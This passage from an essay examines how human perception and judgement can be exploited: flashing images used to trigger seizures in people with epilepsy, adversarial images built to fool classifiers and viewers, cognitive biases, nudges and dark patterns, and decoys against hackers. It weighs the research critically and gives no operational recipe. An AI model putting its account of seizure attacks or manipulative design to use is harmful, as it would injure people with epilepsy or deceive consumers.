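### Flashing images

On 16 December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* on Japanese television included a few seconds of flashing, and 685 children went to hospital. That figure counts hospital visits, not confirmed seizures. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (Jordan and Vanderheiden, 2024) adds that more people sought medical help later that evening, after news reports showed the clip again. An official inquiry concluded that over 10 percent of viewers had symptoms, including headaches and dizziness.

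In a photosensitive seizure, flashing light makes a large group of neurons in the visual cortex fire together in rhythm, and the brain fails to contain the activity. *Visually sensitive seizures* (Fisher, Acharya and colleagues, 2022) reports that between 0.3 and 8 percent of the general population show an abnormal brain response to flashing lights in a laboratory, but only about 1 person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy. It is most common in children and teenagers, and about twice as common in females as in males. Many people at risk don't know it. According to *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings*, 76 percent of the seizures after the *Pokémon* broadcast were the person's first. For those children, the weakness was a kind of zero-day, a flaw that neither they nor their parents knew about.

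The broadcast was an accident, but people have since used flashing images as weapons. In 2008, attackers posted flashing animations on the Epilepsy Foundation's online forums. In 2016, someone on Twitter sent a flashing image with a threatening message to Kurt Eichenwald, an American journalist with epilepsy, and he had a seizure.

In November 2019, during National Epilepsy Awareness Month in the United States, at least 30 Twitter accounts used the Epilepsy Foundation's handle and hashtags to spread flashing videos among its followers. The Foundation filed criminal complaints but could not say how many people the videos had affected, according to a CNN story carried by KTVH. Threatpost reported that the Foundation's feed had more than 33,000 followers. If 1 in 4,000 people has photosensitive epilepsy, a random group of that size would include about eight people with the condition. An epilepsy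 charity's followers probably include many more, which is presumably why the attackers targeted them. In a similar attack, the Epilepsy Society, a British charity, and its followers received more than a thousand malicious posts, and several people reported seizures or ill effects.

Looking away is not a dependable defence because, as Jordan and Vanderheiden note, people take at least 160 milliseconds to react to something they see, and a fast video shows nine frames in that time. Medication helps some patients, but most protection comes from keeping the images off screens. Britain and Japan introduced broadcasting rules in the 1990s, and *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* links such rules to a fall in seizures attributed to television in Japan. According to one model, if broadcasters followed the British rules of 2001, only 0.1 percent of the people who would respond to the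 worst possible flicker on a large television would remain at risk.

Those rules don't apply to individuals posting on Twitter. TikTok now screens uploaded videos for dangerous flashing, Apple's devices can dim it, and a British law of 2023 made it an offence to send flashing images intending to harm someone with epilepsy. Fisher, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) note in *Visually-provoked seizures* that some governments require media companies to screen for such material. All of these measures filter the input without changing the brain, much as the school in the SQL example might block suspicious text without fixing the program behind the form.

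### How to fool an image classifier

An attacker who triggers a seizure with flashing images can't control what happens next. Altered pictures might offer more control, because researchers can already change a picture so that a computer classifies it as almost anything they choose.

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and gives a probability for each of a list of categories. To the classifier, a picture is a long list of numbers. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, each a level of red, green or blue between 0 and 255. An attacker who wants the classifier to label a photograph $x$ of a bear as a truck looks for an altered photograph $x'$ that solves

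$$\max_{x'} \; P(\text{truck} \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i$$

Under this condition, no number may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The attacker calculates how a tiny change in each number would affect the probability of "truck", moves all the numbers slightly in whichever direction helps, and repeats. With $\varepsilon$ at 2, the change is very hard to see, but 150,528 tiny changes that all shift the probability the same way can together change the label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial image.

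This calculation requires access to the inside of the classifier, and nobody has such access to a brain. But adversarial images often transfer, meaning that a picture designed to fool one network also fools others, and a picture that fools several is more likely to fool the next. If a network were similar enough to human vision, an attacker could practise on it and then show the results to people. The network would partly make up for not having a copy of the target to test on, as software attackers do.

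### Testing the pictures on people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, were the first to test this thoroughly. They altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, after adding to each network a layer that blurred images roughly as the eye does. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about 65 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of visual noise, and asked, for example, whether they had seen a cat or a dog. People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on control pictures, which had the same alteration turned upside down. In some trials neither answer was right, and people shown an aeroplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog chose "dog" over "cat" more often than chance would predict.

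The alterations were large enough to notice ($\varepsilon$ was 32, or 40 for the aeroplanes), and the pictures generally did not fool people who could look for as long as they liked. Most of the same researchers returned to the subject in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). In their brief-exposure experiment, the alterations raised error rates by 4 to 9 percentage points over the controls (95 percent confidence interval). Like the 2018 experiment, it had 38 participants, divided among the tasks in exactly the same way, so the data are probably the same and it shouldn't count as a replication.

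The new experiments removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, with $\varepsilon$ between 2 and 16. Each of the three had about 390 participants, who saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose between them. In one experiment, for instance, they chose which of two cat pictures was more like a cat. In another, they might see two pictures of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and choose which looked more like a cat. People chose differently from the same pair when asked about trucks instead, so they weren't just picking the sharper or less distorted picture.

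Across the three experiments, people's choices shifted from an even split by about 3 to 7 percentage points in the direction the networks predicted. In the omelette experiment, with $\varepsilon$ at 2, people chose the predicted picture 52 percent of the time. A network not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3 percent of the time.

The result seems solid, but the effect is small even in a task designed to bring it out. People have no other reason to judge one version of an omelette picture more catlike than another, so a slight alteration can decide their answer. When the researchers simply asked participants what a single picture showed, the participants made relatively few mistakes, even with $\varepsilon$ at 16.

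### Networks as stand-ins for human vision

How much an attacker can gain this way depends on how closely networks resemble human vision. Some early evidence came from "fooling images", meaningless patterns that a network labels with high confidence as familiar objects. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess the network's labels. When participants had 48 labels to choose from, 88 percent chose the network's label more often than chance.

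Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed these data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) and found much less agreement than that figure suggests. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a participant who matched the network on only two pictures counted as beating chance. On average, participants matched it on about 10 percent of the pictures, compared with the 2 percent expected by chance.

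They then ran their own experiments, in which people chose between the network's label for a pattern and three alternatives. One pattern was a fluorescent orange curve that the network labelled a volcano. When the alternatives were random, people picked the network's label 49.8 percent of the time. When the alternatives also suited the pattern (for the orange curve, a lighter, a missile and a table lamp), agreement fell to 28.5 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. People were probably choosing whatever roughly matched the colours and shapes, whereas the network was over 99 percent confident with a thousand categories available. These patterns differ from the altered photographs of the 2023 experiments, so the finding doesn't overturn those results, but it suggests that an ordinary network is a poor substitute for a person.

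Some neural networks are better substitutes for human vision than others. Engineers can make a network more robust to small changes in an image by training it on adversarial images. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used ordinary and robust networks to alter photographs of animals. They showed each picture to online participants for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine kinds of animal it was. Alterations designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect. With a robust network, about 90 percent of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers altered a picture to resemble a particular wrong animal, people chose that animal about 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance.

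This is the best evidence that someone can choose what another person sees, and the effect is far larger than a few percentage points. However, the changes to the pictures were large enough that viewers may have noticed them, which the researchers did not test. They limited the total change to 30 on a scale where two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130. Spread evenly, a change of 30 would move every colour value by about 20 of its 255 steps, ten times the smallest change in the omelette experiment. It's also unclear whether the viewers were wrong. If someone alters a picture of a dog until most people call it a bird, perhaps it has become a picture of a bird. An attacker who controls the picture could usually just post a photograph of a bird, so the alteration helps only if the picture also has to pass for the original with somebody, such as a moderator.

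Even robust networks are an unreliable guide to human vision. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures to which two of four robust networks confidently gave different labels, and asked 60 people which label fitted better. Each network matched people's choices about half the time (48.6 to 51.3 percent), while the majority view of other participants predicted them 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time. The networks' average had to be close to 50 percent, because each choice matched one network and contradicted the other, but none of the four did noticeably better than the rest. Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They matched people's choices 67.3 percent of the time, whereas people agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time.

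These results are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues, because a network can find some changes that work on people and still be wrong about many others. An attacker would therefore have to try the pictures on real viewers. Tuning a network to a particular person might help a little. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), researchers made ambiguous pictures meant to push different people towards different answers. Training on a group's answers improved the network's predictions by about 4 percent, and training on an individual's by about 2 percent. Other researchers train AI adversaries to steer people's choices directly, without a model of vision.

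### How severe are these weaknesses?

| | Müller-Lyer figure | Flashing images | Near-invisible changes | Larger changes from robust networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often does it work? | Nearly always, for most viewers | Unpredictably, even in a susceptible person | 52 percent of the time, where chance is 50 | About 60 percent of the time, where chance is 11 |
| Can the attacker choose the outcome? | No | No | Only which way to nudge | Yes, among nine animals |
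| How many people does it work on? | Most, to differing degrees | About 1 in 4,000 | Unknown, since the effect is an average | Unknown, for the same reason |
| Does the target notice? | Not without measuring | Usually, but too late | Probably not | Untested |
| How long does it last? | As long as they look | Usually minutes, though injuries can last | Untested | Untested |
| How hard is it to repair? | Very, but a ruler corrects the belief | Hard in the brain, easier on the screen | No tested repair | Easy if the original is available |

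Flashing images are by far the most dangerous of these. An attacker can use them to hurt people with epilepsy by causing seizures, but they give no other control over the victim, so they are useless for getting money or votes.

People worry that altered pictures might eventually be used to influence voters. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the politician seem more or less trustworthy. Veerabadran and colleagues added that a weak effect on each viewer could still matter across a large population. That is true in principle, since a shift of 2 percentage points among a million undecided people would change 20,000 choices. But their participants were choosing which omelette looked more like a cat, and had no other information to guide them. A voter usually has other reasons for trusting or distrusting a politician, and neither team tested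 whether an altered photograph would still have an effect alongside those reasons.

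## Biases in judgement and choice

Objects look further away in fog, because people judge distance partly by how sharp things appear. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began a 1974 article with this error and argued that people make similar ones when they estimate numbers and probabilities. People make these estimates with heuristics, quick rules of judgement that usually work but sometimes produce errors, which tend to go in predictable directions. Wylie relied on that predictability when he wrote about identifying and exploiting biases. How useful it is to an attacker depends on how large the errors are, whether they appear outside the laboratory, and whether the attacker can use them to get people to do things they would object to.

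### The biases most often named as targets

Anchoring is the tendency to make estimates that are too close to a number one has just considered. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers, who didn't know that it always stopped at 10 or 65. They asked whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of United Nations members, and then asked for an exact estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who had seen 10 and 45 percent among people who had seen 65.

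The same pair published the standard demonstration of framing, in which describing the same outcome in different words changes people's choices. They told students that a disease would probably kill 600 people. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving everybody, and 72 percent chose the certain option. Another group read the certain option described as 400 deaths, the same outcome, and only 22 percent chose it.

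A default is what happens if a person does nothing. The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that had started enrolling new staff in its pension plan automatically. Among recent hires, 86 percent took part, compared with 37 percent when staff had to sign up. Most of those enrolled also kept the low contribution rate and cautious fund the company had picked for them.

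People who commit the sunk cost fallacy continue with something because of what they have already spent on it. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer arranged for a university theatre to sell season tickets at full price to some buyers and at a discount to others, chosen at random. Full-price buyers went to about 4.1 of the first five plays on average, and discount buyers to about 3.3. The difference disappeared in the second half of the season.

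Present bias is the extra weight people put on whatever comes immediately. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack for the following week, and about half chose an unhealthy one. When the day came, the researchers let them choose again, and 83 percent went for something unhealthy. Economists usually model this by giving a reward of size $u$, which arrives after a delay of $t$ days, a present value of

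$$V = \beta\,\delta^{t}\,u \quad \text{for } t > 0$$

and simply $u$ if it arrives now. The factor $\delta$ covers ordinary impatience and is close to 1 for a single day, while $\beta$ penalises everything that isn't immediate. Someone with a $\beta$ of 0.9 prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only about $99 to them, yet would wait the extra day if both payments were a month away.

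Repetition makes statements seem truer, an effect psychologists call the illusion of truth. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate how true plausible statements seemed, some of them false, in three sessions two weeks apart. The average rating of statements repeated in every session rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of new statements did not rise.

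### Which results held up

In the 2010s, psychologists began to repeat famous experiments on a large scale. In the first Many Labs project (2014), Richard Klein and colleagues tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 separate samples. The framing effect was roughly half its original size, and the sunk cost effect was small. Anchoring was stronger than in the original research, probably partly because the project used true statements as anchors, such as that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York, or less than 6,000. People could reasonably treat these as hints, unlike a random number from a wheel of fortune in a question about Africa.

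The illusion of truth has also held up. Emma Henderson, Daniel Simons and Dale Barr tested 567 people at intervals of up to a month and found that repeated statements received an average truth rating of 4.52, compared with 4.14 for new ones. The gap shrank over time. According to *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems*, a 2025 review by Allred, Richardson and colleagues, each further repetition adds to the effect, but by less than the one before. Present bias looks weaker than the snack experiment suggests, at least for money. In a 2021 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), the average $\beta$ was about 0.95 to 0.97, where 1 means no bias. People seem to show more present bias when putting off work.

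Two other lines of research fared much worse in replications, and both would have been more useful to an attacker than anything above. One was social priming, the idea that incidental cues influence behaviour without people realising. In a 1996 experiment, John Bargh and colleagues had students unscramble sentences containing words associated with old age, and those students then walked more slowly down the corridor. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated this in 2012 with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch and found no slowing. When they led the experimenters to expect slow walking, the experimenters' stopwatch timings did show it. The Many Labs project also tested two priming effects, including the claim that pictures of the American flag make people more conservative, and found effects of almost exactly zero for both.

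Ego depletion is the theory that self-control runs down with use. If it were true, an attacker could exploit it by tiring someone out with small acts of restraint before making the real request. In 2016, 23 laboratories jointly tested the theory on 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A later test in 36 laboratories found an effect of 0.06. Exhaustion may still make people easier to deceive, but there is little evidence that self-control runs down in the way textbooks describe.

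Most of the biases that survived show up when people have no firm answer of their own. Few people know how many African countries belong to the United Nations, and few new employees have a view on which pension fund is best. People in the perception experiments also had no firm answer about the omelette pictures.

### What biases yield outside the laboratory

Most of the evidence on using biases to change real behaviour comes from attempts to help people. One method is the nudge, a change in how someone presents a choice, such as a new default or a reminder, without removing any options or paying anyone to pick one. Researchers have run hundreds of trials of nudges but disagree sharply about what the results show overall.

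Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies covering over two million people. They measured effects with Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. The overall effect, after a correction, was 0.43, which puts the average nudged person ahead of about 67 percent of people who were not nudged. Defaults had a larger effect, 0.62. Results varied so much that the researchers expected about 15 percent of nudges to backfire.

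An average like this can mislead if journals mostly publish successes. Results from small studies vary more by chance, so if only the successful ones are published, small published studies will show bigger effects than large ones. Mertens and colleagues saw this pattern in their data but judged the bias to be moderate. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same studies using several statistical models. Some models estimated how much more likely successful studies were to be published. Others estimated the effect a perfectly precise study would show, given how results shrank as precision rose. Weighting the models by how well they fitted, the team got an average of 0.04, or 0.11 when they used only the most precise result from each study. Nudges that gave information averaged 0.00. For nudges that restructure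 the choice itself, which include defaults, the estimate was 0.12, but the evidence was too weak to say whether the true average was zero.

*No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) used a different correction and reached a similar view of the average, but singled out defaults as an exception. Some nudges could still work well even if the average is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that both corrections assume true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91 percent of the measured effects are positive, a curve centred on zero implies that many harmful nudges went unpublished. But if most nudges do little and a few do a lot, the published results would look much the same without those missing failures. Using a method that doesn't assume symmetry, Replication Index estimates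 an average effect of 0.37 for nudges with positive results, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.60.

Pooling can also go wrong in simpler ways. The largest effect in the collection, 3.08, comes from a study of a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Customers who cleared their plates all counted as having eaten the same amount, which shrank the standard deviation and inflated the effect. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.8. It's also debatable whether giving people more food exploits a bias at all. The blog Data Colada argues that averages over such different studies are meaningless, even when corrected.

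A better way around publication bias is to examine a complete set of trials, including the failures. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers every trial run by two large nudge units, teams that test such methods for American governments. The 126 trials involved 23 million people, and most had never appeared in an academic paper. In trials from academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who did what the nudger wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In the nudge units' trials, the average rise was 1.4 points, from roughly 17.5 to 18.9 percent. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, also found that excluding one paper about banana prices lowers the academic average from 8.7 to 6.4 points.

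DellaVigna and Linos excluded changes of default from their main comparison, and the 1.4 points mostly reflect letters, emails and reminders. For these, the figure seems about right. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* reports that text reminders raised the share of Americans getting a COVID-19 booster within 30 days by 1.05 points. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* found a small benefit from telling people how others behave, across 89 studies, but the benefit disappeared after correction for publication bias.

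Even a real effect may be smaller than it looks. In *Scaling Nudges*, Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025) followed patients who had received text reminders to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Within four weeks, the reminders raised the share of patients vaccinated at the hospital that sent them by 2.8 percentage points, but the share vaccinated anywhere in California rose by only 1.0 points. Over eight weeks, the statewide gain was 0.05 points, indistinguishable from zero. Most of the extra patients would apparently have got the vaccine elsewhere or a little later. The reminders also worked less well on people who had skipped recent flu vaccinations, and across 123 other trials, Saccardo and colleagues found smaller effects where few people were already doing what was encouraged.

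These results should discourage an attacker. A gain of 1.4 percentage points on a million messages is 14,000 people, which could fund a lot of fraud, but the people in the trials were responding to offers that most of them had no reason to refuse, and many would have accepted anyway. An attacker usually wants something the target would object to on reflection, and the trials are not evidence that a reminder or a change of wording would work as well for that.

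### Using hackers' biases against them

Hackers have biases too. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, funds a programme called ReSCIND that tries to slow hackers down by exploiting how they think. One of its projects, GAMBiT, hired skilled hackers to break into a simulated company network over two eight-hour days. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three rounds with 61 people in total. In the first and third rounds, the team planted details meant to set off a particular bias, which it calls cognitive triggers. The second round had none.

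One trigger was a set of accounts with names ending in "-adm" that looked like administrators' accounts but had no special privileges. The team intended it to provoke base-rate neglect, the habit of judging by surface features and ignoring how common something is. Another was a note with login details that offered a fast but risky way forward, alongside a slower, more dependable one. The team associated this with loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than equal gains. Of the 17 hackers who found the note in the first round, 12 chose the risky option.

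The triggers seem to have wasted the hackers' time. In the later trigger round, 49.5 percent of the hackers' commands went to machines on the one route that led to the valuable data, compared with 67.8 percent in the round without triggers. Hackers facing triggers also set off more alarms and got less far into the network. However, the difference in how far they got was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.0495$, against a conventional threshold of 0.05), and most hackers in every round got stuck near the entrance. The rounds took place months apart, so something besides the triggers may have differed. The team found no clear change in the specific behaviours that two of the triggers were designed to produce.

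It is also hard to tell how much the hackers' biases contributed. A hacker with perfect judgement might try a password left in a file, because real companies do leave passwords in files. Defenders have planted fake files and accounts for decades, and these work the same way as false odds do on the gambler in the model by Cybenko, Giani and Thompson. To show that bias made the difference, a researcher would have to compare these decoys with equally believable ones that did not target a bias, and GAMBiT had no such comparison group.

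Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, studied 33 of the same hackers. The triggers did not predict which kinds of attack the hackers used ($p = 0.189$), but scores on psychological tests did. For instance, hackers who did better on a test of reflective thinking spent less effort scouting and more on moving between machines. However, the counts varied over three times as much as the statistical model assumes, which usually makes such links look more certain than they are.

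For *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense* (2025), Hitaj, Denker and colleagues ran hacking contests at two security conferences. Some contestants saw a log file in which half the entries mentioned a web page with no weakness and only a tenth mentioned the page that had one. In one of the two challenges, contestants who saw the misleading material spent 31 seconds on pages with no weakness, compared with 10 seconds for those who didn't. The other challenge showed no significant effect. A 21-second delay offers little protection, though an automated system that produced thousands of them might offer more.

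### Is the mind badly built?

People who call the brain "spaghetti code", as trevor did, often cite research on biases as evidence. Kahneman and Tversky made a milder claim in their 1974 article, that heuristics are "quite useful, but sometimes they lead to severe and systematic errors". They studied errors as vision scientists study illusions, to learn how the underlying process works. But they thought the errors were real and sometimes harmful, and they found them among trained statisticians as well as students.

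The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued since the 1990s that many of these errors come from the tests themselves. In the best-known test, people read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cares about social justice. About 85 percent said that Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But "likely" has several everyday meanings, and people may have judged which description suits her. When Klaus Fiedler asked instead how many of 100 women like Linda would fit each description, the error rate fell from 91 to 22 percent. Kahneman later ran experiments with Ralph Hertwig, one of Gigerenzer's collaborators, in which the error reappeared under some wordings. The effect is therefore less universal than textbooks imply, but misunderstanding does not fully explain it.

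Gigerenzer argues more broadly that a heuristic can only be good or bad in a particular environment. He and Daniel Goldstein asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more people, and 62 percent answered correctly in Chicago, compared with everyone in Munich. The German students had all heard of San Diego, but many had not heard of San Antonio, and they guessed that the city they recognised was bigger. Recognition is a good clue to a city's size because newspapers write more about big cities, but the American students could not use it because they recognised both.

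Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths offer a different defence, which they call resource-rational analysis. They accept that people depart from the rules of logic and probability, and ask whether a mind with limited time could do better. In their account of anchoring, a person starts at the anchor and adjusts in steps towards a better estimate. Each step removes a share of the remaining error, so the early steps help a lot and the later ones hardly at all, but every step takes the same effort. In a simplified version, if the anchor starts $d$ points from the best answer, each step leaves a fraction $r$ of the gap, and a step costs as much as an error of $c$ points, then stopping after $t$ steps costs

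$$C(t) = d\,r^{t} + c\,t$$

Suppose a person starts from an anchor that is 32 points off, and each step of adjustment halves the remaining error but takes effort equivalent to 3 points of error. The sum of error and effort after zero to four steps is 32, 19, 14, 13 and 14. The best policy is to stop after three steps, with an answer that is still 4 points too close to the anchor. A psychologist would record a bias, but removing it would take more effort than the added accuracy is worth. In experiments by Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, people's estimates stayed closer to the anchor when the penalty for taking time was high, and moved further from it when the penalty for errors was high.

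Neither defence is conclusive. Researchers who are free to choose how much time and energy they assume thinking takes can make nearly any behaviour look optimal, and it is easy to invent an environment in which a bias would have helped. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, makes the second criticism of claims that biases suited our ancestors' surroundings, and treats those claims as plausible but unproven. Still, both defences explain why heuristics might be useful, and people usually do better than we would expect if their minds were full of serious flaws. To call the mind badly built, a critic would at least need to describe a design that would do better with the same time and energy.

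### When someone else controls the environment

A well-designed heuristic can still be exploited. Recognition is a useful clue to a city's size because no one is trying to make small cities famous. But a company can buy recognition for its brand with advertising, which will mislead anyone who takes familiarity as a sign of quality. Repetition can be a useful clue to truth in ordinary life, where a true statement probably recurs more often than any particular false one because there are many ways to be wrong. But someone with a budget can repeat whatever they like. SQL was also a sensible design, and it became vulnerable when the Web let strangers enter text that ended up in queries.

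In the anchoring example, a seller can exploit a buyer who thinks efficiently in two ways. The first is to move the anchor. If it starts 64 points away instead of 32, and the buyer still takes the three steps that usually suffice, the answer ends up 8 points off instead of 4. The second is to make thinking harder, with a deadline or forty pages of terms. If each step takes effort equivalent to 5 points of error, the buyer does best to stop after two steps, which also leaves an error of 8. Neither error comes from a fault that a programmer could fix, because the buyer is relying on a habit suited to more honest sellers in the first case and choosing the best stopping point available in the second.

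Defaults influence people partly because people trust whoever sets them. Craig McKenzie and colleagues found that people read a default as a hint about what the person who set it would recommend. Following that hint is reasonable when a caring employer has chosen the pension fund, but unwise when an airline has already ticked the box for insurance.

The lawyers Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested what happens when a designer uses such methods against people. They told about 2,000 Americans that they had been signed up for a data protection service, free at first and then charged monthly. When people had a plain choice between accepting and declining, 11 percent kept the service. In a mild version, acceptance was marked "recommended" and declining took an extra screen, and 26 percent kept it. In an aggressive version with several more screens, 42 percent kept it, but people got angry,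 which they did not in the mild version. The mild version's gain of 15 points is about ten times the nudge units' average. The difference probably comes from obstruction as much as bias, since the designer could keep asking until some people gave up. No one was actually charged, and some people might have cancelled when a bill arrived.

### Training people to resist

If biases are vulnerabilities, training is the nearest thing to a patch. Early attempts mostly failed, but in 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported much better results. Participants either watched a video about biases or played a detective game that tested them for bias, gave them feedback on their answers and let them practise. Across the experiments, the training addressed six biases, including anchoring and confirmation bias. A single session of the game cut bias scores by at least 32 percent immediately and at least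 24 percent two months or more later. The video cut them by about 19 percent at both points. IARPA funded the research to help intelligence analysts with their biases, and later set out to exploit the biases of hackers.

The tests after two months resembled the training, so high scores might only show that people remembered the lesson. To address this, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge trained business students and later gave them a case study without telling them it was a test. Trained students were less likely to choose the answer that merely confirmed their first idea. That is encouraging, but a business school case study is quite different from a fraudster's phone call. A 2021 review led by Hans Korteling found only about a dozen studies that had checked whether such training lasts, and almost none that had checked whether it carries over to new situations.

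Simple warnings reduce some biases less than others. Timothy Wilson and colleagues told people about anchoring before showing them an anchor, but the anchor still affected their estimates. Warnings weaken the illusion of truth, according to Allred and colleagues, although false information can keep influencing people's judgements after a correction.

### How severe are defaults, anchoring and repetition?

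| | Defaults | Anchoring | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does it work? | Often when people have no strong preference: 86 against 37 percent joined the pension plan | Reliably for uncertain estimates, less so for prices of familiar goods | Reliably, but the shift averages less than half a point on a seven-point scale |
| Can the attacker choose the outcome? | Yes, among the options on offer | Only the direction, and roughly how far | Yes for the statement, but not for what people do about it |
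| How many people does it work on? | Most people who face the choice, in varying degrees | Most, including experts | Most, including some who know the right answer |
| Does the target notice? | Often not, and telling them makes little difference | They notice the number but underrate its pull | They may recognise the statement without suspecting the effect |
| How long does it last? | Possibly years, until they revisit the choice | Usually one decision, though a signed contract lasts | At least a month, getting weaker |
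| How hard is it to repair? | Easy for a regulator, who can require an active choice | Hard in the head, easier by looking up other prices | Partly, with warnings |

Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found that random anchors had little effect on what people would pay for familiar goods, although earlier experiments had found large effects. Birte Englich and colleagues had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before suggesting a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a 9 suggested about eight months on average, and those who rolled a 3 suggested about five. The case was fictional, and a real judge would also hear sentences proposed by two lawyers.

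Defaults look like the most serious of the three, because they change what people do and can keep doing so for years. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* puts their average effect at 0.58, though with only 14 results the true figure could be anywhere from 0.17 to 1.00. Telling people about a nudge is a poor defence, since *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that this doesn't change how well it works. Whether people already wanted the option does matter. Even the pension result shrinks over a career. James Choi and colleagues calculated in 2024 that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only about 0.6 percent of income, because people change jobs and take their money out.

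Defaults are also comparatively easy to regulate. Since 2014, EU law has banned online shops from using pre-ticked boxes to add extra charges, and a customer who paid because of one can get the money back. Only the person who designs the form can set the default. The roofer on the widow's doorstep can name a high price and repeat that her beams are rotten, but he can't make a new roof the default.

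## Inconsistent preferences and the money pump

Calling a default or an anchor an exploit requires an outside standard for what the person should have chosen, and the mind has no specification that provides one. Decision theorists can identify one kind of weakness without such a standard. Someone whose preferences run in a circle can fall victim to a money pump, and their own preferences are enough to show that they have lost.

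### How the pump works

Suppose a woman owns bicycle A, and a dealer owns bicycles B and C. A weighs 12 kilograms, B 11 and C 10, and the heavier ones are more comfortable. She doesn't mind one extra kilogram, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But she has to carry the bicycle upstairs, and two extra kilograms are too many, so she prefers C to A. She will pay a dollar to swap any bicycle for one she prefers.

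| Dealer's offer | She now owns | She has paid |
|---|---|---|
| C for A | C | $1 |
| B for C | B | $2 |
| A for B | A | $3 |

She wanted every one of these swaps, yet she has her original bicycle back and is $3 poorer. The dealer can now offer her C again.

### What the dealer needs

The pump works only if she trades whenever she prefers what is on offer, doesn't look ahead, and keeps the same preferences throughout. Each assumption is open to doubt.

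She might prefer C to A but not want to pay a dollar for it. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), replies that anyone who really prefers one thing to another must be willing to give up something for it, however little. That saves the argument but doesn't help the dealer much, since at a cent a swap it takes 300 swaps to make $3. She might also refuse the last trade because she hates paying for something she could have kept. Gustafsson objects that if "A when I could have kept A for free" counts as a different outcome from plain A, we could excuse any series of choices in the same way. But his objection is about what rationality requires, and her refusal stops the dealer whether or not it is rational.

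Looking ahead also defeats the simple pump. If she knows that all three offers are coming, she can work backwards from the last. She would accept A for B at the end, so taking B at the second step would leave her with A after paying $3. She would rather keep bicycle C after paying $1, so she makes the first swap and refuses the second.

However, Gustafsson describes other pumps that work on people who look ahead. In one of them, the dealer announces that he will make up to three offers and leave as soon as she accepts one. First, she can pay him $1 to go away. If she refuses, he will offer B for A at no charge, and if she refuses that, C for A at no charge. She can see that she would accept C at the end, so the second offer is really a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and keeping A for a dollar. She prefers to pay the dollar, even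 though she could keep A for nothing by refusing all three offers. If her preferences would still run in a circle after the dealer added a penny to any of the options, a longer version could cost her over a million dollars.

This reasoning assumes that her choice should depend only on the options still open to her. A LessWrong question, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that this rules out the obvious defence of deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to it. Gustafsson thinks that defence has its own problems as a theory of rational choice. But the assumption is doubtful as a description of people, because most of us can remember what we owned a few minutes ago. The dealer also has to explain his whole scheme in advance, and many people would refuse to trade with him before he finished.

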